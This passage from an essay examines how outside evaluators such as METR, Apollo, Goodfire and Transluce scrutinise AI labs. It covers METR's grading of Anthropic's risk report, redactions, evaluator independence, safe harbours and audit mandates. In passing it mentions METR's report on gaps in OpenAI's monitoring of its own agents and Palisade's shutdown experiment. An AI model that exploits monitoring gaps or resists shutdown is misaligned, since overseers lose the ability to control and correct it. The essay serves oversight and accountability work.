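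The four organisations also have different jobs. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's models, but that wouldn't make it an auditor in Brundage and colleagues' sense. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It had already reported in October on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

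### How METR shows what it checked

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are unusually good examples of how to disagree with a company in public. The clearest is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which responds to a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research.

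METR picked out the main claims in Anthropic's report and gave each one up to three marks. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Agreement" covers whether METR believes the claim, using any other evidence it has. METR also graded each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical issue is one likely to affect the report's key conclusion, so the grades are similar to the distinction between peripheral and central errors.

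METR marked Anthropic's conclusion and argument separately, so it could agree with the conclusion while rejecting the argument. It found significant problems with the reasoning and said that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led it to disagree with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had argued that the risk must be low if AI can't fully automate research. METR marked this step "uncertain" because progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction of research and AI did everything else.

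Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, who estimated how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent, so estimates of 1 per cent and 49 per cent were recorded as the same answer. Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them about it afterwards. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold.

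METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In this case Anthropic had made the error, and METR could find it only because the company shared details that weren't in the public report. METR called the miscount a significant issue, though it didn't change the conclusion.

METR also gave Anthropic several weeks to reply. It received the confidential material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished the review on 27 April. By then it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, so it wrote a second version without the complaint. It published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the updated version, Anthropic's error would have disappeared from the record.

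The review also lists what METR didn't verify. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. It didn't review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence confidential.

METR handles redactions in a similar way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no company removed anything important to the conclusions except where noted. Without such a statement, readers couldn't tell whether the report's best evidence had been cut.

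By November the statement was much less reassuring. METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

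Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the findings themselves. A student could repeat Palisade's shutdown experiment in a week, while only Anthropic and METR can repeat this one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made the related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

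It isn't clear how much METR's reviews have changed Anthropic. In May, METR recommended that the company report earlier signs of faster AI progress. From August, METR was inside the company, studying data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic may have been acting on the criticism, but AI research had also sped up so much by then that the company had its own reasons to want the study.

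### Do evaluators who need access soften their findings?

The most serious objection to embedded evaluators is that a lab can stop inviting them. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluation is independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement, publish without undue influence, and keep testing over time. They cite earlier work suggesting that researchers who rely on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. In their own study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval.

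In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic used as a comparison, work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

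Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The ties that worry Gyges could make the public trust METR less, but they may also make METR more persuasive inside Anthropic, where staff know the evaluators and can't easily dismiss them as hostile outsiders.

People should discount an evaluator's reassurance much more than its criticism if it may be softening its findings to keep its access to a lab. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab has a serious safety problem. A fully independent evaluator would report such a problem 80 per cent of the time, while one who fears losing access would report it only 40 per cent of the time. The chance of a problem falls to about 8 per cent if the independent evaluator reports none, but only to about 20 per cent if the dependent one reports none. If neither evaluator ever invents a problem, the reader can be sure that a problem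 reported by either one is real.

The record so far gives some support to each side. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, according to Bot Mutiny, and Transluce isn't accepting any from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure. METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. But in both the February and August reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low, though that may simply have been correct. One forum commenter who welcomed METR's early reviews pointed out that the process hasn't yet been tested in a case where the risk is large and the company is under pressure to hide it.

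Evaluators now have much stronger publication rights than they did earlier in the year. Anthropic held a general veto for the February review but didn't use it. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Under the newer terms, evaluators can at least say what they couldn't do, and Apollo has already done so. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The newer rights have allowed evaluators to make public complaints that a veto could have blocked, but there is no sign yet that they get evaluators more access.

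A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, not to sue or ban researchers who test a model in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues called for one in 2024. Brundage and colleagues want it to protect only researchers who follow established practice, so that it doesn't excuse carelessness. A safe harbour would help academics who probe public models, but it wouldn't give them access to a lab's internal records or oblige a lab to renew an evaluator's contract. For AI labs this is still mainly a proposal, and nobody seems to have measured whether it would lead to more critical findings.

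A legal mandate could stop a company from ending an audit whose results it dislikes. But American law already required public companies to have independent audits when Enron collapsed, and Enron's auditor had approved accounts that hid enormous problems. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. They also recommend standard contracts, because a company that must have an auditor can still choose a lenient one.

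For now, the independence of outside scrutiny will depend heavily on whom the labs invite back. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. If OpenAI gives Transluce wider access even after a harsh first report, that will be better evidence of independence than any clause in the current agreement.
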